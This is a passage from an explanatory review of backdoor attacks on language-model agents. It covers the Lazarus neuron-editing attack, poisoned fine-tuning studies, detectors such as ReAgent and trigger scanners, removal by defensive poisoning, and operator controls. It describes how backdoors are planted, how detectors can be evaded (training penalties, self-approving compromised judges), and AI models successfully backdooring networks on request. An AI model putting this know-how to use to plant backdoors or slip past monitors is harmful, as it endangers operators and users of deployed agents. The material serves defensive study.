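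This edit used 60 neurons. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* gives the number as "fewer than 10", but that applies only to the simpler attack with one fixed payload.

### Sparse edits on other architectures

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tried a different editing method on 18 checkpoints from 14 architecture families, including two non-transformer designs. The method repeatedly adjusts whichever weights most increase the probability of the target text. The first target was a short marker word.

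Eight of the models produced the marker at the standard edit strength. Two more did with stronger edits, and another did when Tanveer changed the trigger. The remaining seven never produced the full marker, although some of those runs were incomplete. Longer output was harder to produce. In a separate comparison, only three of the ten models wrote a complete tool request, which an attack on an agent needs.

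The damage to the models also varied. In Microsoft's Phi-2, the edit changed about 0.0002% of the weights and left the most likely next token the same throughout eight test prompts. In Phi-4-mini, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 33 to almost 10,900, enough for any user to notice.

A model that resisted a backdoor in these tests may still be vulnerable. Gemma-4-31B-it resisted Tanveer's method but not Lazarus. Tanveer ran most of the insertion experiments only once, so the results are better evidence about particular combinations of model, trigger and settings than about architectures.

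Compression might offer some protection. When Tanveer rounded the edited weights to 4-bit precision, none of the backdoors he tested still produced the full target. But he simulated the rounding instead of using the compressed formats that people download, and an attacker could make the edit after compression or design it to survive compression.

### Write access is enough

Poisoning a model through training requires influence over its data or a training run. Lazarus instead requires write access to the stored weights before deployment, and enough computing power to run the model and adjust a few neurons. This changes who can carry out the attack and when, which matters more than the reduction in computation, since the fine-tuning in *SilentCall* already took just half an hour on four processors.

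An employee with permission to replace the weights could backdoor a model that the company had trained entirely on clean data. An intruder could do the same through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, the routes that Microsoft lists in statements to Help Net Security. Either could act after the last safety evaluation. Reviewing the training data would not reveal the backdoor, and neither would checking the company's records for unexplained training runs. Closed models are also exposed, because insiders can still have access to the weights.

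Cryptographic signatures help more against intruders than against insiders. A signature shows who approved a file and whether it has changed since, so anyone who checks it will notice if an intruder later swaps the file. But if an employee edits the model before the company signs it, the backdoored file will have a valid signature.

Microsoft says that it has not seen attackers use Lazarus.

This kind of attack may also require less expertise than it once did. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five language models the weights of a small neural network and asked them in plain language to add a backdoor. The models could not run the network or see examples of its task. All five succeeded with a classifier of handwritten digits, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed to change only six numbers. Four succeeded with a classifier of photographs, though one of them reduced the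 classifier's accuracy on normal pictures from 92% to 69%.

The third network was a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that sorted news articles into four categories. Only GPT-6 Astra could backdoor it. After the edit, a trigger word made the network label every test article "Sports", while accuracy on normal articles fell from 94.8% to 94.5%. Picking one of four labels is a much easier payload than writing a valid tool call. The researchers also lack complete records of the editing attempts, so how often such a request succeeds is unknown.

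### An idea from a coding agent

In February 2026, the AI agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, discovered the core idea of Lazarus, which is that editing individual dormant neurons and chaining them together can produce a command of several tokens. Zeng and colleagues call the discovery autonomous but also describe it as the result of "a targeted use" of the agent, which suggests that a person had directed it to the problem.

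The researchers told security teams at Microsoft and at outside organisations about the method. They then spent several months testing it on more models and harnesses and developing ways to detect it, and published in November. The delay mainly gave them time to work on detection. With ordinary software, it would give the vendor time to release a patch, but Lazarus has no single flaw to patch because spare neurons are common in these models.

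### Detecting an edit without the original

A neuron that stays inactive on ordinary input but overrides the rest of the model when the trigger appears needs unusual weights. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that searches the last block for such neurons, using five measurements of the size and direction of their weights. AI agents suggested two of the measurements. The detector needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model.

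The researchers also had GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 audit whole checkpoints, allowing up to two hours per audit. The last column of the table assumes that 1 in 1,000 checkpoints has such an edit.

| Detector | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged | Flagged checkpoints that are really edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five measurements | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) | 0.9% |
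| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 (72.8%) | 1 of 103 (1.0%) | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 (56.1%) | 2 of 103 (1.9%) | 2.8% |

The first detector's 0.9% follows from Bayes' rule:

P(edited | flagged) = (0.914 × 0.001) / (0.914 × 0.001 + 0.097 × 0.999) ≈ 0.009.

If a site scanned 100,000 checkpoints and 100 of them were edited, it would catch about 91 of the edited ones. It would also flag about 9,690 clean ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged checkpoints would be edited. For half of the flagged checkpoints to be edited, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, and a test on 31 clean checkpoints is too small to establish a rate that low.

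A negative result is more useful, because only about 1 in 10,000 of the checkpoints that pass would be edited, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the scan. This estimate holds only for edits like those in the test. All the edited checkpoints were Lazarus variants of the same three models, so the detector was trained on close relatives of its test cases. An attacker who knows the five measurements could also try to keep them within the normal range.

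GPT-6 Astra's figure is higher because it was more cautious. It gave no verdict on 102 of the 103 clean checkpoints and never called any checkpoint clean. Claude Opus 5.5 gave verdicts more often and wrongly called 47 edited checkpoints clean. The two models raised only one and two false alarms, respectively, so their true false-positive rates could be several times higher or lower than measured.

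Other edits may be easier to find than those made by Lazarus. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) studied models that process images and text. In that study, an AI agent that could read the weights but not run the model flagged every backdoored checkpoint. Those edits left traces in both the image-processing parts and the language model, while Lazarus changes only one block.

Tanveer built a scanner that does not need the original weights either. It feeds rare and special tokens to the model and searches the output for tool requests. It labelled four of five backdoored files as backdoored, and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean files as suspicious. Because it cleared none of the clean files, an investigator could use it to decide where to look, but not which models to accept. Tanveer also refined its rules on files from the same collection, and the tokens it tries might not include an ordinary trigger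 word such as "django".

### Comparing the weights with the original

A defender who has a trusted copy of the original model can subtract its weights from those of the suspect file. If the file is supposed to be an exact copy, every difference should be zero, and a single altered neuron proves that someone changed it. Unaltered copies never produce false positives, so the base-rate problem doesn't arise. A checksum from a trusted source would reveal the change faster, but wouldn't show where it is.

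The comparison is harder if someone has fine-tuned or compressed the model, because both change weights throughout it. Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons, so a defender who examines neurons one at a time should still notice those changes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic from *SilentCall* is too coarse to detect them. Editing seven of 12,000 neurons could raise it by at most 0.0006, while harmless fine-tuning produced a value of 0.0030 in that study's smaller model.

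Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires the original weights. Tanveer's results support him only in part. In Phi-2, the most heavily edited row of weights differed from the original by 226 standard deviations more than the average row did, far above his alarm threshold of 3. But he also compared three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B with their original:

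| Version | Largest deviation | Weight matrices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | 20.4 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 14.6 | 196 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless data | 14.1 | 196 |

All three set off the alarm. The comparison showed that the weights had changed, but the size of the largest change did not distinguish harmless fine-tuning from an attack. The number of altered matrices did distinguish the direct edit, although an attacker could make that difference less clear by also fine-tuning the model.

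The method also depends on having a clean original. If the attacker trained and published the model, the original already contains the backdoor.

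## Finding or removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A user who has no clean original to compare with can still train a downloaded model further to try to remove a backdoor. Training on ordinary clean data can fail, as *BadAgent* showed, probably because the data never contains the trigger. In August 2026, Huang and colleagues tested a less direct method on agents. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then trains the model to stop reacting to that trigger. This may also remove the original backdoor if the two share some of the same internal mechanisms. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that generate text, but Huang and colleagues believe they are the first to study it in agents that call tools.

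### Planting a known backdoor and training it away

Call the attacker's backdoor A and the defender's backdoor B. The procedure has three phases:

1. The attacker fine-tunes a clean model until A's trigger produces A's harmful action, then publishes the checkpoint.
2. The defender fine-tunes the checkpoint until B's trigger produces B's action. Huang and colleagues call this defensive poisoning.
3. The defender fine-tunes it again on examples in which B's trigger appears but the agent behaves normally. They call this decontamination.

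The defender knows nothing about A, so Huang and colleagues excluded every pair in which A and B shared a trigger or an action. This left 115 experiments, all with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in AgentDyn, a simulator of banking, office and everyday tasks. The nine triggers were three cities, a range of network addresses, four languages and a formal writing style. The seven actions included deleting a folder, emailing an outsider and transferring money.

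In the experiments, B's action came from the same list of seven actions, although the paper describes the defender's backdoor as harmless. A real defender could choose the mildest action on the list, which is creating a calendar entry.

The poisoned examples also taught the agent to write a set phrase, such as "Language trigger detected!", before the harmful call. With this phrase, the researchers could measure whether the agent recognised a trigger separately from whether it acted on it, but a real attacker would have no reason to include the phrase.

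### What happened to the original backdoor

In 15 of the 115 experiments, B failed to install. A defender would notice, because they know B's trigger. The table shows what happened to A in the other 100 experiments after defensive poisoning alone.

| Outcome | Experiments | Effect of A's trigger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | A's action occurs in less than 5% of trials |
| Rerouted | 19 | The agent still announces the trigger in at least half of trials, but takes A's action in 5% or fewer |
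| Partly preserved | 10 | The result falls between the other categories |
| Persistent | 15 | A's action occurs in at least half of trials |

The total is 100, so these counts are also percentages. The abstract gives the 56% as a share of all 115 experiments, but 56 of 115 is 49%.

A case could count as "rerouted" even if A's trigger didn't produce B's action. When Huang and colleagues checked the 19 rerouted cases, A's trigger produced B's action at least half the time in only 8. They also found that in some "erased" cases, the agent no longer announced A's trigger but still responded to it with B's action. The original trigger therefore had no effect in somewhat fewer than 56 cases.

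Rerouting could help a defender who had chosen a harmless action for B, such as creating calendar entries. If the agent later created entries for no apparent reason, the defender would have evidence of another trigger.

A never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities or two languages. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to write the same phrase for both, and that training on B changed which action followed that phrase. If so, the pattern may not hold for a real backdoor, because the agent probably wouldn't write anything that reveals the trigger. The defender also doesn't know which type of trigger to choose.

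Whether a backdoor survived also seemed to depend on which model had written the poisoned examples. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived especially well and rebuilt them with examples from Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max instead of Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5. Both versions worked in every triggered trial before defensive poisoning, which then erased four of the five rebuilt backdoors. Some of this drop may be due to chance, since backdoors chosen because they survived best would probably do worse in any repeat.

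### The effect of decontamination

Huang and colleagues report detailed results for 40 decontamination runs. B's action disappeared in 37 of them and still occurred in 1–2% of triggered trials in the other three. A's success rate was below 5% in 35 of the 40.

The agent was trained to respond to B's trigger in one of two ways. A's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the agent learned to ignore the trigger and continue the user's task, compared with 14 of 18 when it learned to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action. The first method looks better, but the difference depends on only a few runs. The first method also lowered the agent's task success rate by about four percentage points.

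The paper concludes that decontamination removes almost all the backdoors that survive defensive poisoning. This is probably too strong, because the 40 runs included relatively few backdoors that had fully persisted. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from planting B, because the researchers report no comparison with simply training the backdoored model on the same amount of clean data. Training on clean data left *Malice in Agentland*'s backdoors almost intact but largely removed the one that Zhan, Lyu and colleagues planted in coding agents.

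The two backdoors in each experiment also shared a simulator, a prompt template and the practice of announcing the trigger, so training against one may have affected the other more than it would affect a backdoor built by someone else. The researchers used only one model, and they describe testing other agent frameworks as the most important next step.

### Models with several backdoors

An attacker can plant more than one backdoor in case a defender removes some. Huang and colleagues trained models with two, three or four backdoors at once, then applied defensive poisoning with a new backdoor. This erased the original backdoors in 28 of 78 cases (about 36%), compared with 56% when a model had only one. Most of the increase in surviving backdoors came from ones that were rerouted or partly preserved.

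Decontamination still worked on models in which at least one backdoor had survived. Training away only the new backdoor reduced the original ones to below 5% in 19 of 21 cases, although the defender knew none of their triggers.

The researchers also tested an easier situation, in which the defender has somehow discovered one of the original triggers. They trained each known backdoor away directly and measured the others in the same model:

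| Backdoors in the model | Models | Other backdoors cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 of 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 18 of 18 |
| 4 | 3 | 30 of 36 |
| Total | 9 | 52 of 60 (87%) |

The 87% is the chance that removing one backdoor also clears a given other one, which is higher than the chance of clearing all the others. For the models with four backdoors, the separate results imply that removing one cleared all three others in at most 8 of 12 attempts. Removing a backdoor triggered by a network address helped least. After it was removed from one model, a backdoor that transferred money in response to French requests still worked every time.

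### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

The researchers compared the attack success rate with the agent's recognition rate, P(R | T⁺), where R is the event that the agent writes the set phrase.

In three models that had learned to announce B's trigger and decline, the recognition rate was still 100%, but the attack success rate was zero. This shows that a model can lose the harmful action and keep the ability to detect the trigger. The researchers had trained the models to do this, so the result doesn't show that it usually happens.

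Researchers at Inria Paris report a similar separation in *LLM Forensics* (2026). They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to switch from English to French or German after a trigger, then looked for patterns of internal activity associated with the trigger. Some patterns detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Suppressing some other patterns stopped the model from changing language.

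Huang and colleagues looked inside their own models with the J-lens, a method that estimates which words the model's internal state is making more likely. At layer ℓ, it computes the word scores

W · norm(J₍ℓ₎ h₍ℓ₎),

where h₍ℓ₎ is the internal state, J₍ℓ₎ is the average effect of that state on the final layer, and W converts the final state into a score for each word. In one backdoored model, words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35 when the trigger was present. After decontamination, the same input produced a normal reply, and words from that reply dominated the final layers. A few words related to the trigger were still among the ten highest-scoring ones.

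This is weak evidence that the model still recognised its trigger. Before decontamination, trigger-related words had also scored highly when the network address was harmless, so high scores for these words don't reliably indicate a trigger. The researchers had also calibrated the lens on examples from the backdoor's own training data, which a defender would not have. If the model does still recognise the trigger, later training might reconnect that recognition to a harmful action, but this would need a separate test.

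### Why a normal result doesn't confirm success

A real defender doesn't know the trigger for backdoor A and can test only backdoor B. B's success rate ended at or close to zero in all 40 decontamination runs, including the five in which A still worked in at least 5% of trials. The defender can therefore learn almost nothing about A from seeing that B is gone.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 downloaded models have a backdoor, and that decontamination works as often as it did in those runs. The expected number of backdoored models falls to

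10 × 5/40 = 1.25.

That cuts the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 800. But the defender still can't tell which model has the surviving backdoor, because all 1,000 behave normally in tests that don't include its trigger.

Even "erased" leaves some room for harm, since it allows a success rate of up to 5%. A backdoor that works 4% of the time has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 encounters with its trigger:

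1 − (1 − 0.04)⁵⁰ ≈ 87%.

Another way to attempt removal without the trigger is targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while its internal activity is disturbed. Matsuoka reports that this technique improved backdoor removal in the models its developers tested. A defender who used it without knowing the trigger would still have trouble confirming that the backdoor was gone.

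### Comparing the agent's thoughts, actions and instructions

Instead of changing the model, an operator can watch for the moment when a backdoor takes effect. In June 2025, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, introduced ReAgent, which checks whether an agent's behaviour is consistent. It works on agents that write a thought before each action, and makes two comparisons:

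- At each step i, it asks whether the action Aᵢ fits the thought Tᵢ.
- At the end of the task, it asks the model to guess the user's instruction from the thoughts alone, and compares the guess I′ with the real instruction I.

An attacker who changes only the agent's actions risks failing the first comparison, because the actions may not match the thoughts. If the attacker also changes the thoughts to match, the attack may fail the second comparison because the malicious goal may appear in the reconstructed instruction, I′. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a database and the agent also deletes some rows. If its thoughts mention the deletion, I′ will probably mention it too.

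ReAgent uses the agent's own model to do the checking, even though that model may be compromised. Li and colleagues tested it with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral-7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, using backdoors similar to those in the first agent studies. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Task | What the backdoor changes | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Actions only | 24–47% | 3–6% |
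| Operating system | Thoughts and actions | 24–30% | 4–5% |
| Database | Actions only | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Database | Thoughts and actions | 4–10% | 6–8% |
| Shopping | Actions only | 10–48% | 12–22% |
| Shopping | Thoughts and actions | 12–37% | 16–24% |

Three existing defences missed between 46% and 99% of the attacks used to test ReAgent. With GPT-4o on operating-system tasks, ReAgent missed 12% and raised false alarms on 6% of harmless tasks. ReAgent clearly did better in this test, but a shopping agent that flags one harmless order in six would soon annoy its users.

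The paper presents these results as reductions in attack success, but they measure only whether ReAgent noticed the attack. ReAgent compares instructions only after the agent has finished, so a detected attack counts as defeated even if the agent has already deleted the database rows. Only the step-by-step comparison could stop a harmful action in time, and only if the harness waited for the result before executing each call.

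### When a consistent trajectory is still malicious

ReAgent relies on the attacker's goal conflicting with something the agent wrote or the user asked for. It in effect checks whether the agent's trajectory is consistent with the user's instruction, so it can't detect an attack that stays consistent with that instruction.

Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with the example of an agent that always buys Adidas when someone asks for sneakers, which is a reasonable way to carry out the request. ReAgent still caught most such attacks, because the reconstructed instruction often named Adidas when the user had not. But a clean agent also has to choose a brand, which may partly explain why shopping had the most false alarms.

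An attacker could make the purchase harder to question by training the agent to give a plausible reason, such as good reviews or a low price. The agent's thoughts, its purchase and the user's request would then be consistent. The translation agent that always chose Translate_v3 would probably also pass a check for this consistency, since it gave users what they asked for. Detecting these backdoors requires comparing the agent's choices across many tasks, or comparing the agent with one known to be unbiased.

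Asking a compromised model to check itself is also risky. Li and colleagues assume that the model can still analyse its own behaviour honestly, and they did not test attacks designed to evade ReAgent. An attacker who controls the training could teach the model to approve its own malicious steps. Using a different model as the judge, as *SilentCall*'s monitor does, would avoid this problem, but that judge could still miss malicious steps in a consistent trajectory.

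### Recovering a memorised trigger

A defender who could find the trigger could test the model directly. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) presents a scanner that Microsoft developed to find triggers. The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise some of their poisoned training examples.

The scanner prompts the model to make it reproduce memorised text, then looks for fragments that recur in the results. It ranks these fragments as possible triggers by how they affect the model's output and its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the rest. According to The Hacker News (2026), the method needs no additional training or prior knowledge of the backdoor.

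Matsuoka summarises the scanner's results for models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. When the backdoor produced a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. It was less reliable when the payload was insecure code, which varies by request. In that test, it reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of the six models.

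The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but 13 is too few to establish that its false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

Neither payload in Matsuoka's summary is a tool call, so these figures don't show how well the scanner works on agents. It might do well against *SilentCall*, whose payload is the same command every time. Back-Reveal would probably be harder, because its triggers are ordinary words scattered through a question and each call contains a different user's details.

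A trigger may also have no fixed wording for the model to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a test on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional world such as Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was an ordinary question about a Harry Potter book, which would not have activated the backdoor. The test checked the scanner's central assumption but did not run the complete scanner, which tries 510 ways of generating text.

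Matsuoka distinguishes finding a trigger in advance from noticing that one has just taken effect. He cites work in which simple classifiers used the internal activity of *Sleeper Agents*-style models to predict when the models were about to misbehave. The classifiers scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. Agents may be harder to monitor this way, since DAN and Watch the Weights, which also examine internal activity, both did badly on agent backdoors.

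### Reading the trigger from fine-tuned weights

Two papers from November 2026 look for signs of a backdoor in what fine-tuning changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that never runs the suspect model. Let ΔW be the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted model, and x(k) the trusted original model's internal representation of token k. The method measures how strongly the change affects each token,

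σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

and compares the result with ordinary fine-tuned versions of the same model:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation among the clean versions. A token with an unusually high z may be part of a trigger. The comparison with clean versions is needed because all fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. In tests on two small models, the highest-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors.

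In these tests, the payload was to agree with a user's wrong answer to a question about capital cities. The method looks for what the model reacts to, so it might also work when the payload is a tool call, but the tests included no agents. Several agent triggers would still be hard for it to find. It discards tokens that aren't made of letters, so it would miss the year in *SilentCall*. When the trigger is a language or writing style, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments, there is no single token to find.

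An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it by adding a penalty for high σ during training. With this penalty, the method no longer identified the trigger of either backdoor tested, and both backdoors still worked every time.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods that examine changes in a model's weights, internal activity or output. It tested them on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, one of the models in *Kerkoporta*, but none of the payloads was a tool call. The best method used a refined version of the J-lens to translate weight changes into words. In 11 of 12 settings, its top ten words included one that described the hidden behaviour, such as "whale" for a model that secretly steered conversations towards whales.

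A malicious tool call may not contain such a telling word. Back-Reveal's payload, for example, looks like an ordinary search, and many harmless agents learn to search during fine-tuning. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found that extra training could hide a backdoor from methods that examine activity and output, and that rearranging the weights without changing what the model does could hide it from methods that examine weights.

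The search method ranked the trigger as highly in harmless control models as in backdoored ones. The control models were trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. A high rank therefore shows that a model learned to detect a word, but not that the word causes harm, so a defender has to test each candidate.

Backdoors like those in *Kerkoporta* can stay inactive on some projects or in some harnesses even when the correct keyword is present. To test a candidate trigger in an agent, a defender would therefore have to place it in requests, files and tool results, and repeat the tests in the harness and with the tools that the agent will use.

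## What the cases share and what they mean for running a downloaded model

The table compares the main backdoors in agents that work with text. All success rates are for single attempts.

| Researchers | Who tampers | Where the trigger appears | What the agent does | Poisoned examples or edited neurons | Success | False triggers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Publisher or data supplier | Request for sneakers | Buys the attacker's brand | 50 examples | 100% | 0.5–1% | 7 billion |
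| Wang and colleagues | Publisher | Request, web page or shop listing | Runs a program, clicks a hidden button or buys a product | Unclear | 85–100% | 0% | 6–13 billion |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Data supplier | Customer record | Sends out the customer's details | 100 examples | 97.1% | – | 7 billion |
| Hu and colleagues | Author of web pages | File path in the request | Runs the attacker's script | About 500,000 documents | 50.9% | 0% | 4 billion |
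| Zhang and Pei | Publisher | Words in the user's question | Sends out stored details | 125,000 examples per domain | 94.3–98.8% | 0.1–1.2% | 7–20 billion |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Publisher | Date in the system message | Uploads credentials | 3,181 examples | 99.6–99.7% | 0.3–0.6% | 4 and 8 billion |
| Syros and colleagues, lower level | Publisher | Keyword in a project's files | Deletes work, leaks data or lets the attacker in | About 600 examples | 33–63% | 0% | 4 and 9 billion |
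| Syros and colleagues, higher level | Publisher | Keyword in a project's files | The same | About 1,200 examples | 84–95% | 0–5% | 4 and 9 billion |
| Zeng and colleagues | Anyone who can change the weights | Tool output or the agent's own text | Prints a harmless marker | 6 or 7 neurons | 51–99.7% | 0% | 8 and 27 billion |

In every case, the payload is an action that the harness would also accept from a model without a backdoor, so there is no technical error to detect. The attacker's access varies much more, from full control of training to only the ability to publish web pages.

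All of these models are fairly small, so the results say less about the largest open-weight models, which few people run at home.

### Whether the example counts agree

In *SilentCall*, the backdoor never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it often installed with about 1,000 or more. Syros and colleagues give their amounts as a share of about 2,400 clean trajectories, so the numbers of poisoned examples are roughly

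0.25 × 2,400 = 600 and 0.50 × 2,400 = 1,200.

On unfamiliar projects, their attack was unreliable with 600 examples and fairly reliable with 1,200. At first sight, the threshold in both studies is near 1,000 examples.

But *SilentCall* tested its models on conversations much like the training data. In *Kerkoporta*'s comparable test, on familiar tasks, five of the six models trained with 600 poisoned examples attacked more than 90% of the time. By *SilentCall*'s standard, those five backdoors were installed with fewer than its minimum of 750 examples. Syros and colleagues didn't test fewer than 600, so the actual minimum is unknown.

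How much a model learns from each poisoned example also varies between studies. The poisoned examples in *Kerkoporta* include written reasoning that names the trigger, which made the attack far easier to learn. Those in *SilentCall* differ from clean examples only in the date and the extra call with its result.

A publisher can generate as many poisoned examples as the attack needs, so the number required matters more to a developer who trains on other people's trajectories. That developer can't assume that a small number of poisoned trajectories is safe. Boisvert and colleagues needed 100, and Yang and colleagues' shopping agent bought the chosen brand every time after training on 40.

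### Why the rates are hard to compare

How a study defines success can change its results considerably. At the lower poisoning level, one of Syros and colleagues' smaller models produced the malicious call in 41.3% of trials, but the attack worked in only 32.7%, because the model sometimes got the command wrong. *SilentCall* would have reported 41.3%. Zeng and colleagues list their reliance on recorded tasks as a limitation.

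The zeros in the false-trigger column also come from tests of very different sizes. If a model produces no false triggers in n clean trials, its true rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about

3 / n.

Hu and colleagues found no false triggers in 300 harmless requests, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. Each *Kerkoporta* model had none in 100 clean runs, which is consistent with a rate of up to about 3%. *SilentCall* reports a false-trigger rate of 0.3–0.6%, measured over 1,000 requests per model, so its backdoors may well be more selective than the others.

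### What has to happen before any harm

Matsuoka's conditions for data theft translate into five things that must all be true in the same task:

- T: the trigger occurs.
- C: the harness offers the tool that the payload needs, and the model makes the call.
- R: the call runs without anyone stopping it.
- V: something valuable is within the agent's reach.
- X: the stolen data has a way out.

The probability of harm is then a product, in which each factor assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

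P(harm) = P(T) × P(C | T) × P(R | T, C) × P(V | T, C, R) × P(X | T, C, R, V).

If the payload deletes files, the last factor no longer applies. Matsuoka adds that the destruction lasts only if recovery also fails. He describes an imaginary company that uses one agent on laptops, build servers and cloud systems. If the agent's accounts can also change the backups, a single triggered deletion may be permanent.

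An operator usually can't estimate P(T), because the trigger is unknown. The other factors depend on the installation, and the operator can reduce them without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

| What the attacker needs | Control | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backdoored model and its trigger | Traceable weights | Fewer models to choose from, and a check at every update | A dishonest or compromised developer |
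| The right tool | Narrow permissions | The agent can do fewer tasks | Harm through a tool that the job requires |
| A call that nobody stops | Approval of consequential calls | Delays and constant attention | Calls that look routine |
| Something valuable in reach | Separate credentials and backups | More accounts to set up and maintain | Data that the task itself requires |
| A way out for stolen data | Restricted outbound traffic | Blocked downloads and documentation | Deletion, and theft through a permitted service |
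| Enough time before anyone notices | Action logs | Storage, and someone to read them | The first attack |

Combining controls helps most when they fail on different occasions. Suppose that a backdoor makes 1,000 malicious calls, and that approval and separate credentials each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the attack succeeds

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10 times.

If both controls fail on the same badly run machines, the attack succeeds 100 times. This overlap is quite likely in practice, since someone who approves every call without reading it may also run the agent under a personal account.

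### What each control costs and misses

Narrow permissions are the most dependable of these controls because they don't require anyone to recognise an attack. An agent that only summarises documents doesn't need a shell, and without one it can't run a malicious command. But a backdoor can still misuse the permissions an agent needs for its job, such as a customer-service agent's access to customer records or a coding agent's ability to change files.

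Separate credentials reduce what an attacker gains from such misuse. If the agent in *SilentCall* ran under its own account, with a key that opened only one project and soon expired, the attacker would get only brief access to that project. Separate credentials take work to set up and don't protect information the user gives the agent directly, such as the family details in Zhang and Pei's example.

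Having a person approve each call can stop an attack before it happens, but at 10 seconds per call, 500 calls a day take about 83 minutes. Requiring approval only for calls that run commands, change files or send data would save much of that time for a research assistant but hardly any for a coding agent, because those calls are most of a coding agent's work. An automatic monitor such as *SilentCall*'s can check each call first in about half a second, though its perfect detection rate was measured on only one payload.

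Reviewers also need to see each complete call, including the full web address, or they will mistake an attack like Back-Reveal for an ordinary search.

Limits on outbound traffic work best as a short list of permitted destinations, although the agent then cannot install a new package or read an unfamiliar website until someone adds the source to the list. Stolen data may also leave through a permitted site. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a November 2026 case in which malicious software sent stolen credentials out through Hugging Face, a site that anyone who downloads models is likely to permit. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) shows more generally that a container with any remaining network path does not provide full containment.

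A backdoored agent can leave a malicious call out of its summary, so without an action log the operator may never learn what happened. The harness or the operating system should write the log in a place where the agent can't change it. Logging doesn't prevent harmful actions, but if the log shows what was in the context just before the harmful call, investigators may be able to work out the trigger and find other affected tasks.

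### Microsoft's recommendations

Zeng and colleagues published their neuron-editing attack together with advice for the sites that host models, the companies that sell them and the people who use them. They ask hosts and vendors to:

- have AI agents search the weights of every model for unusual neurons,
- compare each model with the base model it claims to come from,
- test agent products against backdoored models as well as prompt injection,
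- show a model's origin and audit status before anyone downloads it,
- warn users that a model can pass an audit and still be unsafe.

Their advice to users covers most of the controls above. They also recommend official releases with a traceable history and warn that a model's popularity is not evidence of its safety. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft's threat intelligence team recommends comparing a checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after every update, and running agent-written code in isolated sandboxes.

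The advice to compare weights suits Microsoft's own attack better than most of the others. Zeng and colleagues expect harmless fine-tuning to change many weights slightly and a planted backdoor to change a few weights a lot, as an edit to seven neurons does. But most of the backdoors in the first table came from fine-tuning, which in Tanveer's comparison looked much the same whether the data was poisoned or harmless. An operator who relied on comparing weights would probably accept *SilentCall*.

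Permissions, approval and logs don't have this weakness, because they work the same way no matter how the attacker made the backdoor. They are also the only controls on Microsoft's lists that still help if the original developer is the attacker. Removing a backdoor by further training is less dependable, since the operator can't test for a trigger they don't know.

### Testing in the harness that will run the model

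Good test results on a model card are weak evidence against a backdoor if the model was tested in a different harness, the program that runs it as an agent. The harness supplies the standing instructions, the date, the list of tools and the format of each tool result, and any of these can be part of a trigger. *Kerkoporta*, for example, describes a tool-dependent backdoor.

The more specific a trigger is to one organisation, the more useful that organisation's own tests are. A public benchmark would probably never contain the company file paths that triggered Hu and colleagues' backdoor, but a test on that company's real projects might contain them many times. The same is true of an internal tool's name or a phrase from the company's standard instructions.

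A useful test therefore copies the installation as closely as possible, with the same model file, tools, instructions and memory. It uses fake credentials and disposable data, and some runs should use future dates. Afterwards, the tester checks which calls the agent made, which files changed and where data went. This takes far more work than a chat test, and it will still miss a rare keyword that nobody thought to include.

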